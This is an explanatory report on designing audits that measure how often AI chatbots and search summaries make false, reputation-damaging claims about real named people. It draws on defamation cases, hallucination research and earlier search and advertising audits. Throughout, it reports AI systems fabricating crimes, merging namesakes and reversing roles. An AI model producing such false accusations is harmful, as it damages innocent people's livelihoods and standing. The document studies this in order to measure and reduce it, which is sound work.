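# Auditing what AI models say about real, named people

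## False harmful claims about real people, and what a rate of them means

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and the summaries that search engines now place above their results. They produce a great deal of text about real people, and some of it harms them with false claims that they were convicted of a crime, committed abuse, or were fired in disgrace from a job they left on good terms. Journalists and lawyers have documented individual cases well, but finding out how often such errors occur, and to whom, requires an audit, which is a study that sends planned queries to a system from outside and records the outputs to estimate how the system behaves.

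One well-documented case involves Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, who has won a Juno, a Canadian music award. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, confronted MacIsaac with an AI Overview, the summary that Google's software writes and often places at the top of search results. In an interview for The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), MacIsaac said it listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor. He had no such convictions. The community cancelled a concert planned for 19 December and later publicly apologised.

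In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, alleging that the summary had also described him as being on the national sex offender registry. He dropped the suit in July (CBC, *Musician Ashley MacIsaac ends lawsuit over Google AI summary*, 2026). Ridder's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) reports that the notice of discontinuance, dated 29 July, gives no reason and that no court tested the claims. The public record therefore covers one bad summary and its consequences, but nobody has published how many searches for MacIsaac's name produced it, or how many other people had a similar summary above the search results for their names that month.

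### How a model comes to produce a false accusation

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts well how text in an enormous collection of documents continues. Because the draw is random, the same question can yield different answers. If each answer has a 5% chance of containing an accusation, about one answer in twenty will contain it, and someone who asks only once will probably miss it.

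This procedure does not look up facts. That matters less for people whose names appear often in the training documents, because the likely continuation is usually also true. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, give Richard Nixon as an example of someone whose misdeeds a model can report accurately. For names that appear rarely, the model falls back on a "best guess", by which they mean a statistical association common in the training data. Mark Lemley, one of the three, is a law professor who has written about trade secrets. ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that he had been accused of misappropriating trade secrets and found liable, while version 4.0 did not make this claim.

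The wording of the question also contributes. In ordinary documents, a question such as "What was Person A accused of?" normally precedes an account of an accusation, so an accusation is the likely continuation. A model trained only to continue text will generally produce one rather than decline. The invented account has the features of a real one, including quotations from nonexistent articles in reputable newspapers.

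Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the argument in mathematical form. They start from a small demonstration: they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts got three different wrong dates. Their analysis then links two tasks, writing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Build a test that consists half of valid statements and half of errors drawn at random from E, and turn the model into a judge by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If err is the chance that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of the test that this judge gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then

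err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off at that threshold, a quantity that the researchers argue is small after the first stage of training. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the training documents do not contain the date, no pattern lets anyone work it out, the judge does little better than chance, and the inequality forces a high rate of error.

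Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts text well must invent some arbitrary facts, at a rate no lower than about the share of such facts that occur exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data occur once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Many private individuals have left little more online than a staff page or one report in a local paper, so facts about them may occur only once in the data.

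These bounds apply to a model that has completed only its first stage of training. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce such errors, and a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes none. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because most of the tests developers use to compare them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these tests, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, compared with zero for "I don't know".

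These theorems don't give a rate of false accusations, because they cover falsehoods of every kind, including ones that rarely hurt anyone, such as a wrong birthday. They also don't establish who is most at risk. After further training, a model may decline questions about very obscure people but still give bad answers about people with a modest public profile. Auditors therefore have to measure whether obscurity raises or lowers the danger.

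Many systems now search the web before they answer. The software copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's input, and the model generates its answer as a continuation of that text. If a person has one accurate web page, this can remove the need to guess. But the model is still generating likely text, and Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis extends to search-and-retrieval models. Searching can also introduce new errors, since the pages may be about somebody else or may be false, and the summary may claim more than the pages support. Google gave a similar account of such failures after MacIsaac's complaint, when its spokesperson Wendy Manton spoke of cases in which "our features misinterpret web content or miss some context", according to The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026).

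A system that only quotes its sources would avoid some false harmful claims. Henderson and colleagues call such systems extractive, in contrast to abstractive ones, which paraphrase and combine sources. An extractive system cannot invent a criminal conviction, but it could still put quotations about two different people together under one name.

### What counts

A false harmful claim is an untrue statement of fact about an identifiable real person that would lower that person's standing.

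Opinions and insults do not count as false harmful claims, however unpleasant they are. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) discusses Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at *The New York Times* who had published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Friends and readers later sent him screenshots of hostile text about him from other chatbots, including the sentence "I hate Kevin Roose" from a Meta model. No one can check that sentence against a record, so it does not count. An invented accusation does count, even if the text does not say the person is guilty, because whether anyone made the accusation is a matter of fact.

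The person must also be identifiable. "John Smith has a conviction for fraud" is probably true of some John Smith, but it doesn't identify a particular one unless it includes details such as his employer and town.

Counting only false claims that harm a person's standing excludes many plain mistakes. Reuben Binns, a professor at Oxford, found a clickbait website that attributed an invented quotation to him and placed him at Cambridge. In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Binns and Edwards (2024) assume that a language model wrote the quotation. Naming the wrong university would not lower anyone's opinion of Binns, but they point out that an apparent association with a disreputable site might.

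The English tort of defamation can be summarised as the publication of false information that tends to damage someone's reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person. The definition for audits is similar but deliberately omits who published the text, whether anyone was at fault and what defences apply, because these concern legal liability. A false harmful claim produced by an auditor's own test query counts even if no member of the public ever reads it, because the aim is to estimate how the system behaves.

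### Four origins of error

Two answers can contain the same false conviction for quite different reasons, and the reason largely determines who is exposed.

Fabrication is a false claim with no source behind it. Examples include the trade-secrets judgment against Lemley and the imaginary embezzlement that ChatGPT attributed to Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, when a journalist was using it. Another is the set of sexual harassment allegations against the law professor Jonathan Turley, which Binns and Edwards describe as without apparent substance. As in the Lemley case, a model can base a fabricated accusation on the person's subject of study or anything else that appears near their name.

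A namesake error attaches a claim that is true of one person to another with the same or a similar name. The clearest example is *Battle v. Microsoft*. Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran and aerospace educator in Maryland who goes by The Aerospace Professor. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* explains that the similarly named Jeffrey Leon Battle belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of Americans who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A search for the veteran on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, produced a short text that introduced him by his professional name and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The text, which the law firm BCLP's note *AI and your business libel risks* reproduces from Battle's complaint, then mentions guilty pleas to seditious conspiracy and to levying war against the United States.

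Nearly every part of that text is true of somebody, but it falsely treats two men as one, and the word "However" makes the switch between them read like an ordinary transition in a biography. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows these cases, wrote in 2023 that he knew of no other site that connected the two men, in a passage carried by Slashdot's *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Sued for Libel Over Its AI-Induced Hallucinations*. If Volokh is right, Bing's software made the connection itself. Merging the two men into one summary also removes a chance for readers to notice the mistake. In an interview for Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh said that a reader of ordinary search results might have seen a story about a Jeffrey and another about a Jeffery and realised that these were two people.

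Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million in July 2023, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland held that Battle had agreed to an arbitration clause when he accepted the terms of his Microsoft account. The judge sent the dispute to arbitration and stayed the case without ruling on libel.

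MacIsaac's case also looks like a namesake error, but one where only the surname matched. He has said in interviews that the claims came from online articles about another man named MacIsaac in Atlantic Canada, according to a May 2026 report by CKOM, a Canadian radio station's news site.

In a role reversal, a model names a reporter, lawyer, witness or victim in a case as its culprit. ChatGPT named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a guilty party in a bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. Microsoft's Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. These errors involve only one person, and the documents about that person are genuine.

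The easiest origin to explain is repetition of a false source, in which the model reproduces a published falsehood from its training data or from a page it has just retrieved. The invented Binns quotation could lead to this. Assuming a model wrote the website's text, that text is a fabrication, but a second chatbot that cited the website for Binns's post at Cambridge would be repeating a false source.

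Some errors fit none of these four categories. Volokh's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, June 2026) describes a pair of lawsuits over text from Google's AI and from Grok, xAI's chatbot. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud in a sale of crypto assets. A federal court found only that Grybniak had failed to register the sale, and the parties settled the rest without any admission. The disputed outputs presented the fraud as established by a federal court. The source is real, and the text has the right person in the right role, but it overstates what the source contains. An auditor should record overstatement separately, because counting it as fabrication would inflate that category with errors that have a different cause.

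Tracing a false claim to its origin takes investigation, and some origins are easier to establish than others. An auditor can prove a namesake error by finding the other person, but can only infer fabrication from a search that found nothing, so a careful report would label it "no source found". The distinction is still worth making because different errors threaten different people. People with common names are exposed to namesake errors, and people whose work puts their names in documents about crime are exposed to role reversal. There is no such obvious marker for who is exposed to fabrication, which is one reason to draw the audited people from a broad list.

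### How serious the claim is

A severity scale keeps an audit from treating an invented bankruptcy and an invented rape as equal, as a single count would. The five levels below are a working convention for audits and have no legal standing. An auditor can adjust the borders between levels, but only before collecting any answers.

| Level | Kind of claim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Error with no effect on standing | Wrong employer, birthday or degree; Binns at Cambridge |
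| 2 | Discredit without wrongdoing | Invented bankruptcy; dismissal for poor work |
| 3 | Misconduct or civil liability | Plagiarism; the trade-secrets judgment against Lemley; securities fraud in a civil case |
| 4 | Non-violent crime, or sexual harassment | Embezzlement (Walters); bribery (Hood) |
| 5 | Violent or sexual crime, terrorism | The claims about MacIsaac and Battle |

Level 1 errors are worth recording because they show how reliable a model is in general, but the rates exclude them because they are not false harmful claims. Context can move a claim to a higher level. Naming the wrong employer is usually harmless, for example, but it is harmful if that employer is an extremist organisation.

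The scale ranks the act but not how firmly the text ties the person to it. "Police questioned her about a theft" and "a court convicted her of theft" concern the same crime but do different amounts of damage, so a second label for suspicion, charge or conviction is useful. Separate counts for each level are better than a single score based on points, because a single score requires deciding how many invented bankruptcies equal one invented sexual offence, and nobody has a defensible answer to that.

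### Four rates

"How often does this model produce false accusations?" has at least four answers, depending on the unit.

The claim rate is the number of false harmful claims divided by the number of all factual claims in the answers. To compute it, someone has to split each answer into single checkable statements, because one sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one. In the Grybniak outputs, for example, one sentence in Grok's text attributed the finding of fraud to both the SEC and a federal court. Volokh judged the part about the SEC true and the part about the court wrong.

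The answer rate is the share of all answers, including refusals, that contain at least one false harmful claim. A model that declines half of all questions can therefore have a low answer rate without being more accurate when it responds, so a report should also give the share of refusals.

The person rate is the share of audited people who are the subject of at least one false harmful claim in a stated number of answers. It is the natural figure for someone worried about false claims about themselves.

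The exposure-weighted rate weights each person by how often the public asks about them. If person i receives a share wᵢ of the public's questions about the audited people, and a share pᵢ of the answers about that person contain a false harmful claim, the rate is the sum of wᵢ × pᵢ over all the audited people. It estimates the chance that the answer to a randomly chosen question from the public about these people contains a false harmful claim.

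In a hypothetical audit, an auditor collects 10 answers about each of 1,000 people, or 10,000 answers in all. Fifty of the answers, about 12 different people, contain a false harmful claim. The answer rate is 0.5% (50 out of 10,000), and the person rate over 10 answers is 1.2% (12 out of 1,000).

The other two rates need further assumptions. Suppose that each answer contains 20 factual claims, for a total of 200,000, and that the 50 bad answers contain 60 false harmful claims in total. For the exposure-weighted rate, suppose also that users ask real questions about each of the 12 people equally often.

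| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim rate | 60 of 200,000 claims | 0.03% |
| Answer rate | 50 of 10,000 answers | 0.5% |
| Person rate, 10 answers each | 12 of 1,000 people | 1.2% |
| Exposure-weighted, if the 12 draw 0.1% of real questions | 0.001 × 50/120 | 0.04% |
| Exposure-weighted, if the 12 draw 10% of real questions | 0.10 × 50/120 | 4.2% |

The results range from 0.03% to 4.2%, though all of them come from the same fifty bad answers. A company that wanted to look good could quote the claim rate and lower it further by making answers longer, since each extra harmless sentence adds to the denominator. A critic could quote the person rate and raise it by collecting more answers about each person.

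The person rate can't be interpreted without knowing how many answers were collected about each person. With one answer for each of the 1,000 people, an answer rate of 0.5% would mean on average five bad answers about five people, so the person rate would also be 0.5%. As more answers are collected about the same people, the person rate can rise but not fall. With ten answers each, the fifty bad answers could concern as few as five people, if every answer about them was bad, or as many as fifty, with one bad answer each. The same answer rate of 0.5% is therefore compatible with any person rate from 0.5% to 5%. The invented result of 12 people is near the lower end. On average, about four in ten answers about those 12 people were harmful, while the audit found no harmful answers about the other 988. An average over all 10,000 answers doesn't show this concentration, which is the most important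 part of the result for those 12 people.

The exposure-weighted rate is the closest to what the public encounters, but it is the hardest for an outsider to compute. The companies that run the systems hold the records of what users ask, so an auditor has to use substitutes such as search volumes. The rate is also biased towards famous people, because users ask about them more often. A private person may be the subject of only three questions a year and so carry almost no weight, but those questions may come from an employer, a landlord and a concert organiser. The weighting is right for measuring how much falsehood a system shows its users, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the falsehoods do.

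### Why collected incidents give no rate

Counting the known cases would be easier than measuring a rate, but a rate also needs a denominator, which incident lists lack. By Volokh's count, the two Grybniak suits were the eighth and ninth in US courts over allegedly defamatory AI output. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a broader list in its monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on MacIsaac, *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation*, sorts the case by industry, type of harm and principle at stake. The entry doesn't give the number of searches or summaries, because the monitor works from news coverage, which doesn't include that figure.

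The numerators are incomplete too, because a false answer becomes an incident only if somebody asks about the person, the person hears of the answer, someone keeps a copy, and the person complains to a newspaper or a court that takes an interest. Hearing of the answer is perhaps the step most likely to fail. Krueger and Osler compare this kind of chatbot output to gossip, which involves a speaker, a hearer and an absent subject. Roose found out because acquaintances sent screenshots, and MacIsaac because the First Nation told him why it was cancelling. If an employer reads a summary and drops an applicant without saying why, the applicant doesn't learn of the summary and so can't complain about it.

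Nine lawsuits are little help in estimating how many harmful answers models have given, as some invented numbers show. If one harmful answer in 100 comes to the subject's attention, and one in 10 of those subjects sues, nine suits correspond to 9,000 harmful answers. If the proportions are one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, nine suits correspond to 90 million. The court files don't help to choose between these figures. The records of the suits are also thin. The law firm Haynes Boone notes that most of the reported cases have either settled or are still in progress.

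Incident lists mislead about who is falsely accused as well as how many people are. The people in them include a musician, a mayor, a radio host, several law professors and a newspaper reporter. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a running list of Volokh's posts, adds the political commentator Robby Starbuck and Jimmy Keene, the subject of a television series, who sued Google over output that described him as a convicted murderer. Prominent people have acquaintances who look them up and easier access to lawyers, which is at least as likely to explain why they appear on these lists as prominence attracting false accusations. Several Canadian firms offered to represent MacIsaac for free, and few private citizens would get such offers.

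An incident is also hard to re-examine. Google has said that its AI summaries change frequently, so repeating MacIsaac's search a month later would reveal little about what the software displayed in December or how often it did so.

Cases like these show that a kind of error occurs, and sometimes how it occurs. Without Battle's complaint, an auditor might not think to look for people who share a name with a convicted criminal. To measure a rate, however, the auditor has to fix the list of people and the number of questions before seeing any answers. The denominator is then known in advance, and a false answer counts the same whether the person would have sued over it or never heard of it.

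## How audits of search engines and online advertising were done

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the audit study to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who used it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the in-person version, researchers hire testers of different races to apply for the same job or loan and compare how they fare. But two testers always differ in more than race, and researchers who expect discrimination may subtly produce it. In a correspondence test, researchers instead send real employers equivalent written applications under different names.

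A famous example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They answered job advertisements with nearly identical résumés, some under names typical of white Americans and others under names typical of Black Americans. They chose the names with the greatest imbalance between the two groups in Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979. The résumés with typically white names drew 50% more callbacks, and because the qualifications were the same, the names must account for the gap.

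That control depends on inventing the applicants, which limits its use for studying false accusations, because an invented applicant has no real history to check an accusation against. Researchers can still use invented people to test whether a name alone changes a language model's output, as name-swap tests do, but they need real people to count false claims. Real people differ in profession, fame and history as well as in name, so the auditor can't attribute a difference in output to the name alone.

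### Five designs for auditing a platform

Sandvig and colleagues proposed using the audit method to study internet platforms. A housing audit samples many landlords to estimate how common discrimination is, while an online audit usually investigates one company's system, partly because online markets are so concentrated. At the time, Google handled as much as 98% of searches in some countries. The researchers described five audit designs, which differ mainly in how the auditor gets the data.

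In a code audit, the auditor reads the program itself. Companies usually keep their code secret, and publishing it could help spammers. Even with the full code, an auditor might not learn much, because the behaviour of a complex program depends on the data it processes. The discussion site Reddit published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did. They eventually fed it data to find out. This problem is worse for language models. Some developers publish all the numbers that make up a model, which lets an auditor run a copy that never changes. But the auditor can't tell from reading those numbers what the model will output about a particular person, and still has to query the model.

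A non-invasive user audit collects information about people's normal use of a platform, through a survey or from records they agree to share. It doesn't disturb the platform, but people's memories are unreliable, and users differ too much for the auditor to isolate a cause. It would also work badly for false claims about private individuals, since few users in any sample will have asked about a given person.

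In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated queries and saves the results. The auditor doesn't pretend to be an ordinary user and may connect through an API, the channel a company provides for other programs. An auditor who sends a list of names to a chatbot's API is running a simple scraping audit. The design has no random assignment, so it can measure a pattern but not establish its cause. Many platforms also forbid automated collection in their terms of service.

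In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users through invented accounts, and the researcher can change one characteristic at a time, as in a correspondence test. A crowdsourced audit recruits people to do what the programs do. Sandvig and colleagues considered the crowdsourced audit the most promising design, partly because rules against bots are unlikely to apply to people.

For *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023) had 99 people install a browser extension that ran 88 searches on YouTube about the 2020 US presidential election. It collected results from each person's own account and, at the same time, from a private window without their history. The search results barely differed between the two windows, but the videos that YouTube queued to play next differed a great deal. An audit with simulated users, whose histories are thin and artificial,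 could have missed this difference. For chatbots that keep information from earlier conversations, the same comparison would show whether results from an empty account hold for people who use the chatbot every day.

### Sweeney's study of arrest adverts

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) is the closest precedent for an audit of false accusations. The study began when Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that a search for her own name brought up the advert "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records and had no arrest record under that name. Searches for three women called Jill brought up neutral adverts from the same company, although it held arrest records under all three names. The paper tested whether this pattern held beyond hand-picked examples.

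Sweeney combined first names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's list with those that the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt had drawn from Californian birth records, and added Latanya and Latisha, for a total of 63 distinct names. The adverts appeared only when a search matched an exact first and last name, presumably one in the company's records, so she needed the full names of real people. She found professionals by searching Google for phrases such as "Ebony PhD", and other people through PeekYou, a people-search website.

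The resulting list had 2,184 full names, 835 with Black-identifying first names and 1,349 with white-identifying ones. One first name, Diamond, produced no usable full names. To check that the first names were a reasonable guide to race, Sweeney looked at photographs, which she found for 1,428 of the names. Black people appeared in 88% of the photographs for Black-identifying names, and white people appeared in 96% of those for white-identifying names.

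Between 24 September and 23 October 2012, Sweeney searched for each full name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, a news site that carried adverts supplied by Google. She cleared the browser's stored data before each search and saved the pages. On Reuters she counted Instant Checkmate adverts containing the word "arrest". On Google she also counted those that mentioned criminal records or history. The last column below was calculated for this report from her counts, treating each advert as belonging to a different name.

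| Site | First names | Instant Checkmate adverts | Suggesting arrest | Share of these adverts | Share of names searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 | 60% | 35% |
| Reuters | White-identifying | 638 | 308 | 48% | 23% |
| Google | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 | 92% | 40% |
| Google | White-identifying | 66 | 53 | 80% | 4% |

Sweeney used a chi-square test to check whether chance could explain the difference between the groups. On Reuters, 599 of the 1,126 adverts, or about 53%, suggested arrest. (One passage in the paper gives 544, but the group counts add up to 599.) If the type of name made no difference, about 260 of those 599 would have appeared with Black-identifying names, but Sweeney counted 291. For each category, the test squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides it by the expected count, then adds up the results.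 The total for Reuters is 14.32, and chance alone would produce a total that high less than once in a thousand times. The total for Google is 7.71, which chance alone would match or exceed less than once in a hundred times.

The test treats every advert as independent evidence, but adverts for the same first name tended to be alike. The word "arrest" appeared in 86% of the Instant Checkmate adverts for people called DeShawn, 81% of those for people called Dustin, a white-identifying name, and only 25% of those for people called Imani, a Black-identifying name. Each group had only 31 usable first names, so the evidence is probably weaker than the test result suggests.

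The size of the gap also depends on the denominator. Sweeney's percentages are shares of the adverts that appeared, and on Google the gap is modest, at 92% to 80%. But few white-identifying names brought up any Instant Checkmate advert there, so as a share of all the names searched, the gap is about tenfold. This second comparison may reflect more than race, however. Among the names from PeekYou, the site's score for online presence averaged 6.5 for white-identifying names and 4.4 for Black-identifying ones, and online presence may affect which adverts appear.

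Sweeney could not establish why the difference arose. An advertiser can give Google several versions of an advert. Google's software at first treats them as equally likely to attract a click, and then shows the most-clicked versions more often. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more arrest adverts for Black-identifying names, or it might have supplied the same adverts for all names and the public clicked on the arrest versions more often when the name sounded Black. The company's founders told Sweeney that they had assigned the text by groups of last names, not first names. If so, clicks are the likelier explanation, but Sweeney could not check this from the adverts alone, because both causes would produce the same counts. Auditors of chatbots face the same limit, because they can find that a model produces more accusations against one group without being able to tell whether the cause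 is the training data, later training or the web pages it retrieved.

The study also didn't measure whether the adverts were accurate. Sweeney reports checking only a handful of names for arrest records, and some of the other people may well have had them. Testing a hypothesis about the wording of adverts didn't require more checks, but an audit of false claims has to check every accusation it finds.

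### Searching for a member of Congress

*Searching for Representation* (Lurie and Mulligan, 2021) tested whether Google led people in California to the correct member of the US House of Representatives. This question has a definite right answer because every street address in a US state belongs to one congressional district, which elects one member. The searches contained place names rather than politicians' names, as in "San Diego rep name".

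To find realistic wording, Lurie and Mulligan paid 150 people to look up their representative and write down every search they made. They asked participants to imagine needing help with a Social Security cheque, which people of any political party could relate to. Participants reported 166 searches, some as vague as "my congressman". The researchers made about two dozen templates from these and filled them in with 146 zip codes, 117 towns and other places, and 36 counties. They chose California partly because they expected it to be one of the easier states for Google, since an independent commission draws its districts and tries to keep communities together.

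A script collected 1,803 pages of results between 3 and 5 May 2020 and the same number between 11 and 13 May. Lurie and Mulligan looked only at the top result on each page. They counted it as "likely to mislead" if it named just one representative from the state and that answer was wrong or incomplete. An irrelevant result, such as a job advertisement, didn't count, because a reasonable person would keep looking. Lurie did all the labelling once the two had agreed on the definition. The rule may be too lenient, since survey participants who saw a list of several representatives often just picked the first.

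About 12% of the top results were likely to mislead in each round, 211 in the first and 210 in the second. The rates were higher, 16% and 17%, for featured snippets, the short extracts that Google displays above the ordinary results as a quick answer. Snippets for the city of San Diego, which spans five districts, mostly came from the Wikipedia article on the 52nd district and gave only its representative, Scott Peters. Lurie and Mulligan found no Wikipedia article with the wrong representative. The error arose because Google's software displayed an accurate passage about one district as the answer for the whole city.

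Between the two rounds, a little over a week apart, the top result changed for 30% of the searches, but the share of misleading results stayed at 12%. An audit can therefore produce a repeatable rate even when many individual results change, which is encouraging for anyone auditing a chatbot.

### Autocomplete suggestions for politicians

Search engines also suggest ways to finish a query as someone types, and these suggestions can hurt people. Bettina Wulff, the wife of the former German president Christian Wulff, took legal action against Google in 2012 because searches for her name produced suggestions related to "escort" and "prostitution". According to *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (Haak and Schaer, 2022), the news coverage made the problem worse because it led more people to search for the suggestions and click on them.

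Haak and Schaer audited Google's search suggestions for 55 leading German politicians. A search produces at most ten suggestions, which is too few to analyse, so they also typed each name followed by every letter from a to z. This gave up to 270 suggestions for one politician. They then entered each suggestion as a new search and repeated this eight levels deep. Over two days in February 2022 they collected 21,407 suggestions.

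Many of these suggestions had nothing to do with the politician. "Wissing", for example, is the surname of a federal minister and also the name of a town. They therefore cut the branches that had drifted away from the original name. They also dropped Gerd Müller, a former minister, because most of the suggestions were about a more famous footballer of the same name. Dropping him made sense for a study of topics but would be a mistake in an audit of false accusations, because people with well-known namesakes are the most likely to be confused with someone else.

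After software had sorted the suggestions by topic, Haak and Schaer found that women's names drew more political suggestions and fewer place names than men's. The evidence for the political difference is weak, because the p-value of 0.045 was just under the usual threshold of 0.05 and this was one of at least sixteen comparisons. At that threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result in sixteen comparisons.

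*Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, an audit of search suggestions for 818 male and 420 female politicians, suggests the opposite. Political suggestions appeared about one place lower in the list when the politician was a woman. Both results can be true, because one concerns the mix of suggestions across many linked searches and the other concerns their position in a single list. They show how much a finding about groups can depend on the choice of measure.

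### Which controls carry over to chatbots

Two people who type the same search can get different results for reasons unrelated to the subject of the search. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) lists several: the search engine updates its index, its data centres hold slightly different versions, results depend on the user's location, and the company runs experiments on some users. The researchers controlled for these sources of noise when they compared results for 200 Google users and 100 Bing users. On average, personalisation changed 11.7% of the results on Google and 15.8% on Bing. The controls were designed for search engines, so their effectiveness on chatbots has to be inferred from how chatbots operate.

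**Simultaneous queries.** Auditors send the searches they want to compare at the same moment, so that they don't mistake an update to the search engine for a difference between users. Timing also matters for chatbots, because companies replace their models and chatbots that search the web draw on pages that change daily. An auditor who compares doctors with lawyers should therefore mix the two groups throughout the collection period, rather than ask about all the doctors first. Careful timing doesn't remove the randomness in a chatbot's answers, however.

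Hannák and colleagues measured noise by running duplicate queries from two accounts set up identically. They treated any difference between the two accounts' results as noise and counted only differences beyond that level as personalisation. Sweeney's list allowed a similar check by accident, because 62 full names appeared on it twice. On Reuters, the two searches returned different adverts for 37 of these names, the same advert for seven and no adverts for 18.

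Duplicate queries are even more important in chatbot audits. Search auditors use them to measure noise they want to remove, but an accusation that a chatbot makes in only some of its answers is part of the result. One duplicate is also far too few. If an accusation has a 5% chance of appearing in each answer, there is about a 90% chance (0.95 × 0.95) that neither of two independent answers will include it.

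Earlier searches can affect later ones. Hannák and colleagues, working from Boston, searched Google for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, and the results included the chain's shops in Hawaii. Auditors avoid this by using new accounts or a clean browser. Perreault, Lee and colleagues opened a blank browser for every query in *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024), an audit of election searches that produced more than three million pages of results.

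The equivalent for a chatbot is to start a new conversation for each question, with any memory feature turned off. This control carries over well, and skipping it would distort the results more than in a search audit, because the earlier conversation is part of the text that the model continues. If an auditor asks about a fraud trial and then about an accountant, the first question could make an accusation in the second answer more likely. The drawback is that the results show only what a user with no history would see.

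**Fixed location.** Hannák and colleagues tested several user characteristics and found that only being logged in and the location of the user's internet address had a measurable effect on search results. Location is also easy to get wrong. Lurie and Mulligan tried to make about 900 searches appear to come from different congressional districts, but all of them came from central California, so they had to discard the duplicates. Perreault and colleagues set the location with map coordinates, compared it with the location printed on each page of results, and dropped 86 of their 872 locations because of errors.

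For a chatbot that answers only from its training, location should matter little unless the software passes it to the model. If the chatbot searches the web, location may affect which John Smith it finds. The auditor should then hold the location constant and try to confirm it, which may be difficult if the chatbot doesn't show the location it used.

Experiments run by the company are harder to deal with, because an outsider usually can't tell which version of a system produced an answer. Spreading the questions over several accounts at least reduces the risk that one experimental version will affect the whole audit.

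### What breaks when the output is an answer

Search results and adverts are easy to count. Instant Checkmate used 18 advert templates on Reuters, and Sweeney could classify them by looking for the word "arrest". The same method would fail on a chatbot's answers, because it would flag "she has never been arrested" as an accusation and miss the accusation in "he left after money went missing". A correct answer about Martin Bernklau, the German court reporter, could also mention many crimes that other people committed. A person or trained software therefore has to read each answer and decide what it claims about whom.

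Like chatbot answers, the search results and adverts in earlier audits varied. Sweeney's duplicate names often got different adverts, and nearly a third of Lurie and Mulligan's top results changed in about a week. But a search audit can usually treat a page of results as a snapshot of the system at that moment, while a single chatbot answer is only one of those the system could have given. An auditor who asks once about each person can still estimate the answer rate across the whole list, but can't say much about the risk to any one person on it.

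Evidence from chatbots is also harder to share. A search result links to a page that other people can visit, which is how Lurie and Mulligan traced the San Diego answer to a Wikipedia article. A chatbot's answer may exist only in the auditor's files, and someone who repeats the question may never get the same text. The auditor therefore has to save the full answer with the exact question, the date, the settings, the model version and any sources the chatbot cited.

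The biggest change is that a language model's claim may have no source. In these older audits, every output came from something a person had written or typed, such as an advertiser's template, a Wikipedia article or other people's searches, and the auditors studied which material the systems displayed. A language model can generate a claim that someone was convicted of a crime when no one has ever reported such a conviction. Lurie and Mulligan could look up the right representative for any address, but no public list exists of people who have never been convicted. To label such a claim false, an auditor has to search the places where a real conviction would have been recorded, then decide how strongly finding nothing suggests that the claim is false.

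## Choosing the people to ask about

An audit's rate applies only to the kind of people the auditor asked about, and the same chatbot can have different rates for different groups. A data protection authority may want to know what share of a country's residents the chatbot falsely accuses. The company that runs the chatbot may care more about the people its users ask about, who are probably better known on average. A medical association will want the rate for doctors. The auditor should choose the group before looking for names, because that choice determines the sampling frame, the list from which the auditor draws people.

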